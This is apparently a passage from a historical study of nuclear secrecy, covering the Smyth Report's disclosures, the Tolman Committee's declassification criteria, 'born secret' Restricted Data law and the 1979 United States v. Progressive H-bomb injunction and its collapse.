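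In 1962 Smyth listed the effect, which xenon causes, among the major secrets his report had not disclosed. He was right that the August edition did not identify xenon as the cause, but it did disclose that the problem existed and was serious. A reactor designer who knows that can look for the cause before the effect shuts down a plant.

### How much the report helped the Soviet Union

The Russian translation was typeset by mid-November 1945, and about 30,000 copies appeared in January 1946. Many went to scientists and engineers in the Soviet bomb project, who consulted the book when they ran into obstacles. The novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote that he had a copy for two nights in a labour camp and later lectured on it to other prisoners in a Moscow cell.

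Soviet leaders already had much more detailed information from Fuchs and other spies. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who also replied to Graham, calls the report "pedagogically useful" to other countries, which still had to fill in the details.

That seems a fair description of its value. Beria could give every engineer a printed book, whereas showing spies' reports to thousands of them would have endangered his agents. The report may also have reassured Soviet officials who distrusted their agents, because it agreed with what the agents had sent, although a very suspicious reader could have taken both for American deception. It could not help the Soviet Union find uranium or keep its first production reactor running. It probably saved the Soviets some wasted effort and training, and perhaps some months of work, rather than years.

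Smyth thought that nobody could measure how much published information or espionage had helped other countries. He guessed that both mattered less than the basic science and the certainty that a bomb would work, and by 1962 even a delay of a year or two no longer seemed very important to him. He had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. He also pointed out that the United States had released no official information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one quickly. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union began work on the hydrogen bomb with experience it had lacked in August 1945.

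The report was probably more useful to countries with no spies at Los Alamos. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a pioneer of the French weapons programme, called its details invaluable to any country starting atomic work. He said that nothing is more important in a wide field of research than knowing in advance which approaches can succeed. He still thought the United States had been right to publish, because complete silence would have led to leaks.

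### The overall picture

Critics in 1945 had already objected that the overall picture was the most valuable part of the report, because a country that knew the route to a bomb could discover the details by following it. Szilard was one of them, and he made his objection public that September, mainly, in Wellerstein's view, to attack Groves. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the report a serious breach of security, and in 1952 Dwight Eisenhower complained that it had even revealed where the production plants were.

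Groves answered that newspapers would find out anyway which methods had produced the material for the bombs and roughly how those methods worked, so he concentrated on protecting the details. He had a point, since the plants were enormous and half a million people knew something about the work. But newspapers would have published the story in pieces, some of them wrong, and a foreign government would have had to decide which to believe. Smyth put the correct pieces in order, and the army vouched for them.

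Manley heard a similar argument about later technical compilations from some reviewers, who thought that collecting facts in one volume did more damage than releasing them separately. He conceded that a compilation helped a rival, but he expected any reasonably active competitor to compile the information without help. This is probably true of a government with trained physicists and a good library, but less true of one that is still deciding whether to start and may not know which facts belong together.

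Tolman himself worried about revealing the overall picture a few months later. The declassification committee he led from November 1945 advised giving each reviewer only the part of its guide he needed, because the complete guide showed the project as a whole. The guide also listed what was still secret, so it was more sensitive than Smyth's report. The critics were probably right that the outline of the project was more useful to a rival than any single detail in the book, but it is much more doubtful that Groves could have kept that outline secret for long.

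### How the bomb became a physicists' achievement

The rules also affected how people remembered the project. Physics was the easiest part to release, so Smyth wrote mainly about physicists. But according to figures Wellerstein cites, the Los Alamos divisions that dealt explicitly with physics had about 20 per cent of the personnel in August 1944, compared with 22 per cent for chemistry and 28 per cent for engineering and ordnance. Chemists and metallurgists wrote Smyth angry letters for years afterwards.

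Readers could easily overlook how much the report left out. The chapter on gaseous diffusion, a method for separating uranium isotopes, explained the principle with basic calculations and looked thorough. But Smyth said nothing about how the project made the special barriers the method depends on, and he only hinted at the severe corrosion the plant's designers had to overcome. Anyone building a plant would have had to solve both problems.

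The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation was the first serious study of the report, attributes its emphasis on physics to the security rules and to Smyth's own idea of what counted as interesting science. Wellerstein accepts both reasons and thinks readers of her work have underrated the second. Physicists had started the project and largely ran it, and they saw fission as what made this weapon different from all others.

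Another historian, Jimena Canales, has suggested that officials wanted to keep the public from associating the bomb with chemical weapons. Wellerstein rejects this because he has found no document connecting that worry to the report. The chronology also counts against it, since Smyth and Tolman finished the text by 31 July and officials began to worry seriously about comparisons with poison gas only after Japanese reports of radiation sickness in late August.

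Graham goes further than Press Schwartz and calls the report a successful misinformation campaign that left a falsified story of the bomb. Von Hippel objects that the report's contents were accurate. Its omissions did create a false impression, but "falsified" is too strong, because Smyth wrote in his preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis and that he had left out many interesting developments. He could not name them without revealing part of the secret.

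### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report could not settle every later request to publish. Scientists wanted more freedom to discuss their work, and contractors wanted to use reports they had written during the war. On 2 November 1945 Groves appointed a committee of seven scientists under Tolman, including Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Urey. It first met on 13 November and delivered its first report four days later.

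Smyth and Tolman's rules had been tests that each item had to pass. The committee instead asked reviewers to weigh reasons for and against release. As Quist lists them, there were eight reasons in favour:

- The information would advance general science, nonmilitary nuclear science or military nuclear science (three separate reasons).
- It would advance general technology, nonmilitary nuclear technology or military nuclear technology (three more).
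- People outside the project already knew most of it.
- Others could readily obtain it by theory or minor experiments.

The three reasons against release were damage to American military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to the government's patents. The committee expected the balance between release and secrecy to shift as reviewers gained experience, science advanced and international relations changed.

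The committee sorted information into three classes. Class I was for immediate release. Class II was information that would benefit the country in the long run but bore directly on producing or using nuclear energy, and its release depended on international events. The committee wanted to withhold Class III, which included weapon design and stockpile sizes, until the threat of atomic war had really diminished.

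These classes reversed some of Groves's cuts. According to Manley, the committee put most of the chemistry and metallurgy of the project's special materials in Class I, and most of their nuclear properties in Class II. Groves had removed metallurgy from the Smyth Report because outsiders could not get the materials. After the war, some reviewers still argued that releasing such information was pointless because nobody could use it. Others answered that facts about one element can help a scientist understand something else. The committee gave such benefits much more weight than Groves had, and it released the chemistry of fluorine because industry needed it.

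The committee also considered a ninth reason for release, that the information "cannot be kept secret", and decided that it was not a proper criterion, although Groves had justified the Smyth Report largely on the ground that complete secrecy was impossible. Quist does not give the committee's reason, but the two related criteria that it accepted suggest one. A reviewer can check whether people outside the project already know something or could discover it with a minor experiment, but the claim that a secret will eventually get out is a prediction that someone who wants to publish can make about almost anything.

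In August 1946 Manley and three other senior reviewers who applied the policy came close to making the same prediction, telling Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over in 1947, was stricter. That March it told its staff that, for certain topics, they could not cite information released in a foreign country after 30 March 1946 as grounds for declassifying the same information at home.

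## The Progressive case: the law and the injunction

The Atomic Energy Commission got its powers over information from a new kind of secrecy law. During the war Groves had relied on army regulations and the Espionage Act of 1917. Congress thought the Espionage Act too weak to protect atomic secrets, and in early 1946 news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada strengthened that view. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the new law would have left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators could not find a workable line between the two, so the Atomic Energy Act that became law on 1 August 1946 covered nearly all of both.

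### Restricted Data and "born secret"

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Data left the category only if the Atomic Energy Commission decided that publishing them would not adversely affect the nation's defence and security. Congress replaced the Act in 1954, largely so that American companies could build power reactors. The new Act added weapon design to the definition and let the commission release data that posed no "undue risk", so officials could accept a small risk in return for a benefit.

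Under the presidential orders that govern most other government secrets, information is not classified until an authorized official decides that it meets the definition of a secret. Restricted Data needs no such decision, because anything that fits the Act's definition belongs to the category from the moment someone originates it, and officials can only remove it. This is why people call it "born secret" or "born classified". Neither phrase appears in the definition, and the Act does not call Restricted Data classified, though its rules for declassifying the data imply that it is.

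The data also need not belong to the government. Suppose a physicist without a security clearance works out a new weapon design at home, using only textbooks. The law does not forbid her to think of it, but she may not tell anyone who lacks authorization. On Quist's reading, she might not even have the right to keep her own notes.

The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* sets out two offences. The more serious is disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It could carry the death penalty until Congress removed that penalty in 1969. The lesser offence requires only "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or "to secure an advantage to any foreign nation". In 1979 it carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of $10,000. Both offences cover people who obtained the data lawfully. The "reason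 to believe" test is easy for the government to satisfy, because an official can give someone that reason by sending a warning. The government's complaint against *The Progressive* argued that a warning had this effect.

A prosecution comes after publication, but another section of the U.S. Code lets the government act sooner. If the commission judges that someone is about to break the Act, the Attorney General can ask a court to forbid it. Such an order against a magazine is a prior restraint, a government or court order that blocks publication in advance. By 1979, the Department of Energy had inherited the commission's powers.

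For three decades, a request from the commission had been enough to stop private publication or research. In March 1950 it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium with centrifuges when the commission asked them to. The *Progressive* case is the only lawsuit over Restricted Data that Quist knows of against a private party who refused. A 1998 rule again requires an official act to classify private work, and only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can do it, personally and in writing. The first such decision, in June 2001, concerned a laser method of separating isotopes.

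### A secret assembled from open sources

Howard Morland was a freelance writer who had taken a few undergraduate science courses, served in the air force and worked as a commercial pilot. In 1978 he was lecturing to opponents of nuclear power and wanted a model warhead that he could open in front of an audience. Morland (2005) recalled that he hoped to show the bomb as an industrial product assembled from parts. Then Sam Day, the managing editor of *The Progressive*, assigned him to visit the factories that made those parts. The magazine was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000.

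Morland had a travel allowance of $500 and took the unclassified tours of six of the seven component factories. He studied drawings of a hydrogen bomb in two encyclopedias, one of them illustrating an article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the weapon. He read congressional records, questioned officials and put the problem to audiences, and a student at the University of Alabama gave him an early clue. None of the five best-known experts he interviewed both knew the secret and was willing to help.

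Morland learned the most by showing people a drawing and listening to what they corrected. In November 1978 he showed one of the encyclopedia drawings to a Manhattan Project veteran at Los Alamos, who mentioned something missing from it. That remark let Morland combine the two drawings into one design. Livermore had made its experts answer the Nth Country physicists in writing to prevent this kind of leak. An outsider can also collect such reactions from several people who don't know what the others have let slip.

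Morland and his editors wanted to show that the most famous secret in the country was no longer secret. In a sworn statement, Morland argued that officials used a myth of secrecy to stifle debate on nuclear weapons. He quoted Oppenheimer's remark that no responsible person offers an opinion where he believes that somebody else knows the truth. If so, officials who merely seem to be the only ones with the information also become the only ones whose opinions are respected. Morland wanted to include the technical passages because a general complaint about secrecy would not have dispelled the myth. His editors later added another motive. When the draft reached Washington and Morland grew alarmed, they told him that it would make a great test case against the Atomic Energy Act.

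Day sent the draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, who later described the affair in *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981). They sided with the magazine in court, but at the time they thought Morland could have made his case with much less detail. One of them, George Stanford, telephoned Day to warn that the article might reduce the bomb's mystique and so prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Bostrom would call this risk an attention hazard. Day replied that mystique did not deter governments with the means to build hydrogen bombs. He thought it only kept the public ignorant.

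### The department's offer

The draft reached the government by two routes. A graduate student who had a review copy passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had for years challenged his students to work out the secret. Rathjens telephoned the magazine and urged it not to publish. When the editors refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy and told the editors he had done so. Day then submitted the article to the department and asked it to check the article's accuracy. DeVolpi and colleagues date Day's submission to early March, but according to the court record, the department received his copy on 27 February.

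According to the trial judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren 1979), the department's general counsel telephoned on 1 March to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, met the editors and told them that the department did not want to stop the whole article. He offered to help them rewrite the secret portions so that the rest could appear. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a restraining order.

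The government wanted to delete about 20 per cent of the article. *A judge uses "prior restraint"*, in *Time*, gave the article's length as 3,350 words, so the deletions came to roughly 670 words. The disputed passages covered three concepts about how the fission explosion in a hydrogen bomb sets off fusion.

The government sued on 8 March. The local judge disqualified himself, and the case went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. He said at the hearing that he would want to "think a long hard time before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda.

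### What the experts swore

The Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy all swore that publication would help the bomb spread. Their statements carried authority but added little evidence, and one official conceded that he was not a scientist and was relying on the other affidavits. The technical case came from weapons physicists. Jack Rosengren, a government consultant, swore that no public source correctly described the type of design used in American weapons. Robert Thorn, acting director of Los Alamos, thought the article was perhaps as suggestive as the original outline by Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam.

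Bethe, the most eminent witness, had led the theoretical work on the fission bomb during the war and had since chaired a panel that assessed foreign weapons programmes. He swore that the article contained errors but correctly described the essential design. He did not believe scientists outside government programmes knew these concepts, and he expected publication to speed up other countries' work substantially. In a second affidavit he added that foreign scientists would give more weight to a serious magazine than to a daily newspaper.

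Theodore Postol, one of the four Argonne physicists, swore for the defence that any competent physicist who saw the drawing in Teller's encyclopedia article would reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours". Seven other physicists filed nearly identical statements. Postol had never worked on weapons, which made him a fair example of an outsider. But he had read Morland's draft before he retraced the reasoning, which is much easier to do when one already knows the conclusion.

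Two defence witnesses, Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder, were harder to dismiss because they worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Kidder, who had once had extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs, called Rosengren's affidavit misleading and partly wrong. Kosta Tsipis, an academic physicist, swore that the article fell far short of what a country would need to build the weapon, but that it could shorten the total time needed.

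Bethe and Kidder went on arguing by letter after the injunction. On 1 May Kidder wrote that a systematic search was bound to find the published articles he had in mind, and that a study group comparing them would inevitably deduce the secret. Bethe replied that they disagreed over whether the articles should be "considered independently, or collected together". Critics of the Smyth Report had raised the same question in 1945 about the overall picture it gave. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, a later article in *The Progressive*, reported that the case record contained more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts stating at least one of the three concepts. This supports Kidder's argument, though a source that states one concept may be of little use to a reader who doesn't know that it belongs with the other two.

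The government also claimed, in a sealed affidavit by Rosengren and another witness, that somebody with access to secrets must have guided Morland. He could not properly answer this charge because he and the editors had chosen not to seek security clearances, so they could not read the sealed papers that their own lawyers were arguing over. Two of the Argonne physicists, who did have clearance, later examined the government's analysis and found nothing to justify the charge. The physicists were partisans, but their finding is supported by the fact that nobody was ever prosecuted.

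### Warren's reasoning

Warren began from the rule that courts apply a heavy presumption that any prior restraint violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. To his knowledge, no American court had ever issued an injunction of this kind against a publication.

The Supreme Court described an exception to this presumption in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), saying that a government at war might stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships or the location of troops. Warren held that technical information on the hydrogen bomb was now comparable to troop movements, since a nuclear war could start without warning or preparation. The analogy is strained, because an enemy can use a printed sailing date to sink a ship within days, whereas a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years and a large industry to build the bomb.

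The magazine relied on the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren found three differences between the cases. The history described events between three and twenty years old. The government had given no cogent reason why publishing it would endanger national security, beyond possible embarrassment. In the magazine's case, Congress had also passed a specific law. Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the law, because the danger met the test that two justices had set in 1971.

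Warren's version of that test was less strict. The justices had asked whether disclosure would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren left out "surely" in his memorandum, and in his conclusions of law he wrote of the "likelihood" of such injury.

On the facts, Warren found that the article contained vital concepts that he could not find in public. Two of the sentences in this finding follow the government's affidavits almost word for word. He also accepted that an author can create a secret out of public pieces, because it takes skill to recognize what is relevant and to guess correctly. His example was the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who worked out the energy of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The calculation needs only the radius *r* of the fireball at a time *t* after the explosion, and the density of air, ρ:

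*E* ≈ ρ*r*^5 / *t*^2.

A fireball about 140 metres in radius after 0.025 seconds gives

1.2 × 140^5 / 0.025^2 ≈ 10^14 joules,

or about 25,000 tons of TNT. The usual official figure is about 21,000. Anyone could buy the magazine, but few readers could have done this. The example also works against Warren, because a government that wants a hydrogen bomb will employ people like Taylor. The difficulty of assembling the pieces protects the secret best against readers who could never have used it.

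Withholding the article might still delay a capable government, and Warren cared most about delay. By 26 March he no longer spoke of handing anyone a bomb. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote, and the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but it could give a medium-sized country a "ticket to by-pass blind alleys". To show that simple ideas can be hard to see, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had left the multiplication of neutrons out of an equation for the chain reaction, and that for about a year nobody noticed. He added that time can decide a war, as when Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to change the outcome.

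Warren also pointed out that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American success. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only six countries had openly tested a nuclear explosive, and five of them had gone on to the hydrogen bomb. That suggests the fission bomb was the main barrier. According to one of the government's affidavits, excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, those five countries took between two and nine years to get from the fission bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The article could have saved a country that already had fission bombs some of that time.

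Warren could find no plausible reason why the public needed technical details for an informed debate. The Argonne physicists objected that experts who spoke publicly on arms control often relied on such details. But they had told Day that their view of this particular article was much the same as Warren's.

### Can an unlimited loss justify any restraint?

Warren's deciding argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe precious rights, but a later court could correct the mistake. Wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which would end freedom of speech too.

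The argument for the injunction had the same form as Szilard's case for silence in 1939. In both, suppression is justified if *psL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that publication leads to disaster, *s* is the chance that suppression prevents it, *L* is the loss from the disaster, and *c* is the harm done by suppression. If *L* has no limit, *psL* exceeds *c* for any *p* and *s* above zero. A judge who accepted this argument would also have to suppress Teller's encyclopedia article, and probably university courses in nuclear physics, since each adds to the chance that another country builds the bomb.

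An unlimited loss also appears on the other side. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, swore that the country's security lay in open debate and not in secrecy. Let *q* be the chance that suppressing such articles contributes to a nuclear war. If *L* is unlimited, both choices carry an unlimited expected loss and the comparison gives no answer. With a finite *L* the test becomes

(*ps* − *q*)*L* > *c*,

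and the probabilities matter again. Warren thought that publication would harm the cause of non-proliferation, so he presumably believed that *q* was smaller than *ps*. He may have been right, but he needed evidence for it, and pointing to the size of the disaster could not supply any.

Suppose then that the loss from a disaster is a million times the harm done by the injunction, and leave *q* aside. Five things must happen for the article to cause a disaster that the injunction would have prevented. A country must want a hydrogen bomb and be able to build one, it must have no other source for the ideas, it must notice the article and believe it, it must gain time from it, and it must use the weapon in the time gained. If each has a chance of one in ten, given the ones before it, the combined chance is one in 100,000. The expected loss is then ten times the harm done by the injunction, and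 the injunction is justified. If two of the five have a chance of only one in a hundred, the expected loss is a tenth of that harm and the injunction is not justified, but nobody in the courtroom could have known which of the two cases they were in.

Congress faced a similar problem in 1980, when it let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold security information about nuclear plants. By Quist's account, an early version of the law covered any information whose disclosure "could have" a significant adverse effect. A conference committee objected that officials could then withhold information without showing "even the slightest probability" of harm. It also rejected "is likely to", which would have required better than even odds of harm, and Congress settled on "could reasonably be expected to". Warren's key findings were that Morland's article "could" help a medium-sized country to move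 faster and "could" materially reduce the time required.

The sound part of his argument, which Szilard had also relied on, is that silence can end later but publication is final. That is a good reason for a short delay while a judge establishes the facts, but a weaker one for an injunction with no fixed end. A ruling of this kind is also not so easy to undo, since a later government can cite it against another publication.

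### The offer of mediation

The American Civil Liberties Union had asked Warren to appoint independent experts to judge how dangerous the article was. The government opposed this, arguing that the dispute was about judgement, not fact. Warren declined because he thought a panel would only add to the opinions he already had. But whether a physicist could work out the three concepts from the encyclopedias was partly a question of fact, and a panel could have tested it by giving the published sources to physicists who had not seen Morland's draft. Livermore had run a longer experiment of that kind with the fission bomb.

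He was more impressed by a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of the country's Nobel laureates. Its director, Jeremy Stone, who had not read the article, urged the two sides to settle out of court. He argued that *The Progressive* could serve its purpose while accepting most of the deletions, and that it had a responsibility to other publications to be careful not to provoke a First Amendment fight that the press might lose. The federation expected similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA.

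On the morning of 26 March, Warren announced his reasoning but delayed the injunction until two o'clock so that both sides could consider mediation. He proposed a panel of two senior weapons scientists, two media representatives, and a respected lawyer or retired judge as chair. All five would need clearance and would report within ten days on the specific deletions. The magazine refused. The New Zealand newspaper the *Press* reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979) that the magazine's lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court the editors did not regard their First Amendment rights as negotiable. Warren said he was disappointed, because he had hoped to avoid setting a dangerous precedent.

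Warren issued the injunction on 26 March, though some accounts give the 28th. He dated his memorandum the 26th but signed the formal findings on the 28th, and the findings refer to an injunction entered "this day". The restraining order was due to expire at five o'clock on the 26th, and the *Press* reported the injunction on the 28th, when it was still the 27th in Milwaukee. Middle Tennessee State University's entry on *United States v. Progressive, Inc* also gives the 26th. The injunction was to last until a full trial, but the government dropped the case in September, before an appeal court had ruled on any of Warren's reasoning.

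## Why the injunction against The Progressive failed

Warren's injunction bound the magazine, its two editors and Morland, but not other newspapers or people doing research in libraries. By September 1979, others had published much of what the government wanted to suppress.

Copies of the draft were already circulating when the government sued. Morland (1999), in *The Holocaust Bomb*, recalled that he had been giving them out since January to people who had helped with a phrase or put him up for the night. The court ordered him to name every recipient, and the FBI went to question them. A peace activist in Honolulu responded by inviting the agents to a meeting, and had apparently invited the press too. The agents left him alone. Another copy turned up in Australia, and the Department of Energy got the Australian government to confiscate it.

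### How a lawsuit confirms a guess

Before the lawsuit, Morland's article was one of several conflicting accounts of the hydrogen bomb by people who had never worked on one, and a foreign weapons designer had no particular reason to prefer it to the others. The lawsuit provided a reason, because the litigation by its nature confirmed the disputed information as "essentially correct". The government's own lawyers admitted this in a sealed memorandum that DeVolpi and colleagues quote.

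Suppose that a reader gives the article a 10 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that the department would sue over a correct account nine times in ten, but over a wrong one only one time in twenty. Once it sues, the chance that the article is right rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67 per cent.

If the department sued over wrong accounts as often as correct ones, the figure would stay at 10 per cent. An objection is informative only because officials object selectively, which is why people who handle secrets learn never to confirm or deny what outsiders publish. In principle, the department could have hidden which accounts were correct by objecting to wrong ones too. Morland pointed out that the Atomic Energy Act would have let it classify his article even if he had got everything wrong. But the department would then have had to go to court over every incorrect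 account of how a bomb works.

The government's public affidavits removed most of the remaining doubt about whether the article was correct. Rosengren, the government's weapons consultant, swore that Morland had identified the type of design used in American weapons. He added that this type was more efficient and practical than any other known, which Morland had not discussed. The *Washington Post* printed his affidavit on 18 March. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, swore that the article described the basic principles of the weapon. If officials would swear to such things nine times in ten when an article was correct and once in a hundred when it was wrong, the reader's confidence that the article was correct would rise from 67 per cent to more than 99.

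Rosengren's comparison with other designs may have revealed more than the confirmation did. A country starting work on a hydrogen bomb would have several ideas to test, and he had told it which one the Americans preferred after decades of testing. The government understandably filed such statements because it had to convince a judge that the article was accurate and dangerous. But it could have filed the revealing ones under seal, as it did with others.

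Deletions gave readers clues too. Postol, the Argonne physicist who testified for the magazine, attached the same list of references to a public affidavit and a sealed one. When officials released a censored version of the sealed affidavit, they cut the page numbers from its list but left them in the public one, despite a warning about the problem. Anyone who compared the lists could see which pages the censors cared about. Soviet translators may have learned something in the same way from the sentence on reactor poisoning that Groves cut from the Smyth Report.

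### A reporter repeats the search

The publicity also prompted other people to research the hydrogen bomb in libraries. Joe Manning, a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, spent a week in public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan, Illinois, and published his own articles on the bomb on 30 April and 1 May. Knoll said in a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that the magazine had known nothing about Manning's work. The injunction prevented Knoll from saying whether Manning's articles were accurate.

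Experts at the Department of Energy noticed that Manning had repeated some of Morland's mistakes. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reports that this made the experts more suspicious that insiders were helping both writers. The *Sentinel*'s managing editor replied that the two might have used the same public materials. Shared mistakes do suggest a shared source, but that source could easily have been public, such as a misleading caption in an encyclopedia.

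James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, was not very worried about the *Sentinel*. He thought foreign intelligence services were unlikely to have discussed the significance of Manning's articles unless somebody with authority confirmed them. He was probably right, but the same was true of Morland's article until Schlesinger's department went to court.

### The reports on the open shelves

In May the American Civil Liberties Union sent a student named Dimitri Rotow to look for useful documents in the Los Alamos laboratory's library, where he had found mistakenly declassified papers a year earlier. This time he looked under "W" for weapons in the card catalogue, and within half an hour he found a progress report from the Livermore laboratory on its weapons work in June 1956. It gave the results of tests and calculations. Officials had declassified it by mistake in July 1975, and it had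 been on the open shelves since April 1977.

A similar report from 1958 had been on the same shelves until May 1978, when staff of a Senate subcommittee found it and the library withdrew it. The Progressive reported that the government eventually admitted mistakenly declassifying scores of documents at least as secret as Morland's article. On 23 May, when nobody from the government had yet asked him who had copies of the 1956 report, Rotow told the subcommittee that he knew of several dozen and had mailed at least six himself.

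Theodore Taylor, a former designer of nuclear weapons, called this the most serious breach of security he knew of in the American weapons programme since the war. The physicists who supported the magazine agreed that the report should have stayed secret. Morland had described general ideas that a physicist might work out, but the report contained test measurements that a physicist could not get by reasoning alone.

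The magazine's lawyers now argued that the injunction was pointless because the secret was already out. They wanted their experts to examine the 1958 report, but the department did not want anyone else to read it. To avoid that, the government signed an agreed statement on 11 June, conceding that the report revealed all three disputed concepts and that a competent scientist who had read it would learn nothing significant from Morland.

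Four days later Warren refused to lift the injunction. He sealed his reasons, so the editors could not read them. He held that a mistaken declassification does not legally place a document in the public domain, and that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had seen the reports. Los Alamos had received 590 known foreign visitors from 52 countries in the two years when at least one of the reports was on the shelves. The government replied that nobody had shown that any visitor had found the reports, understood them and passed them on. This was true, but the government bears the burden of proof in a prior restraint case, so the uncertainty should have helped the magazine.

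Warren dismissed the *Sentinel* articles as speculation. He quoted a 1975 appeals court ruling that a reporter's guess differs from a statement by an official "in a position to know". The distinction is sound, but it also counts against the lawsuit, because Brown and Rosengren were in a position to know and had said publicly that Morland was essentially right.

### The letter to Senator Glenn

The four physicists from Argonne, including DeVolpi, had tried to warn the government about this. When they got no response, they wrote on 25 April to Senator John Glenn, who chaired the subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They explained how the public affidavits, read together, identified the American design, and asked for an investigation. The subcommittee sent the letter for comment to the Department of Energy, which classified it about five weeks after the physicists mailed it.

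By then it was too late to recover the copies. Hugh DeWitt, the Livermore physicist who had testified for the magazine, had mailed one to Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, only hours before he learned of the classification. Hansen sent copies to newspapers and took one to his congressman. On 11 June the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts. Two days later it printed the whole letter despite a government order not to, and the government did nothing. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, reports that seven newspapers eventually published the letter.

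The Michigan Daily (1979) printed a text in which the physicists warned that bootleg copies of Morland's article were bound to circulate, and that the government had now certified them. They also suggested, without direct evidence, that officials might have confirmed the article deliberately, to make it look more dangerous and so win a legal precedent for censorship. It seems at least as likely that the lawyers wanted strong affidavits and that nobody with the power to stop them thought about foreign readers.

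The department could defend classifying the physicists' letter, because it combined scattered public statements into an argument, and together such statements can reveal more than each does alone. But the physicists had used only what an attentive reader could find in the court file. Classifying the letter confirmed that their argument was worth following and gave student editors a reason to print it.

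### The appeal and Hansen's letter

The appeal court in Chicago and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the case. In its August brief the government argued for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. This alarmed newspapers, including some that had sympathized with the government at first. The *New York Times* had called a week or two of restraint tolerable on 11 March, but turned against the government two weeks later. Three judges heard the appeal on 13 or 14 September (DeVolpi and colleagues' book gives both dates).

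Hansen had meanwhile run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources. Entrants' designs went to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one the department classified would win. Hansen could not tell a good design from a bad one but the department could, so the contest relied on confirmation by suppression.

In August Hansen set out his own conclusions in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and he asked why the government had not prosecuted several prominent people who, he claimed, had revealed secrets. He apparently had not seen Morland's article. The department classified the letter and obtained a court order to keep the *Daily Californian* from printing it. But Hansen had again sent copies around the country, and on Sunday, 16 September, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small paper run by striking newspaper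 workers, printed the letter in full. Nobody had warned the paper that the letter was classified, because the government did not know the paper had a copy.

The government gave up the next day. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, a Justice Department spokesman cited the publication of Hansen's letter when he announced that the government would drop its cases against both *The Progressive* and the *Daily Californian*. (DeVolpi and colleagues give the 17th as well as the 16th for the letter's publication, but the news reports place it the day before the withdrawal, which was on Monday the 17th.)

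The stated reason fits poorly with the government's earlier argument. In June it had insisted that Morland's article was uniquely accurate and complete, and that less precise accounts in other publications changed nothing. Hansen's letter contained obvious errors and described the central idea only vaguely, so by the government's own argument it should not have changed anything. The government also had a strong motive to stop before the appeal court ruled, since the judges might have found part of the Atomic Energy Act unconstitutional. Knoll had said in June that Justice Department lawyers were letting reporters know they wanted to be rid of the case. The letter probably gave the government an excuse to drop it, although it also made further secrecy harder to maintain.

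The Justice Department opened a preliminary criminal inquiry at the same time. Energy officials thought some wording in Hansen's letter resembled the government's sealed briefs, and they suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore. DeVolpi and Marsh, who were cleared to read the briefs, could not find the resemblance. Babcock and O'Toole reported that some Justice Department lawyers thought any prosecution would be flawed because the government had admitted accidentally disclosing many of the same secrets. On 4 September 1980 the department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

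When the government dropped the case, it asked the court to keep protecting the sealed papers because some of them were more sensitive than Morland's article. To persuade the judge, it had written a better account of the bomb than the article gave. By Morland's count, it had also issued 68 temporary security clearances to lawyers, typists, expert witnesses, judges and court staff.

### What Morland got wrong

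*The Progressive* printed the article unchanged in its November issue. A month later it published a page of corrections by Morland, who estimated he had got two and a half of the three concepts right. He had misunderstood one step in how the energy of the fission explosion acts on the fusion fuel.

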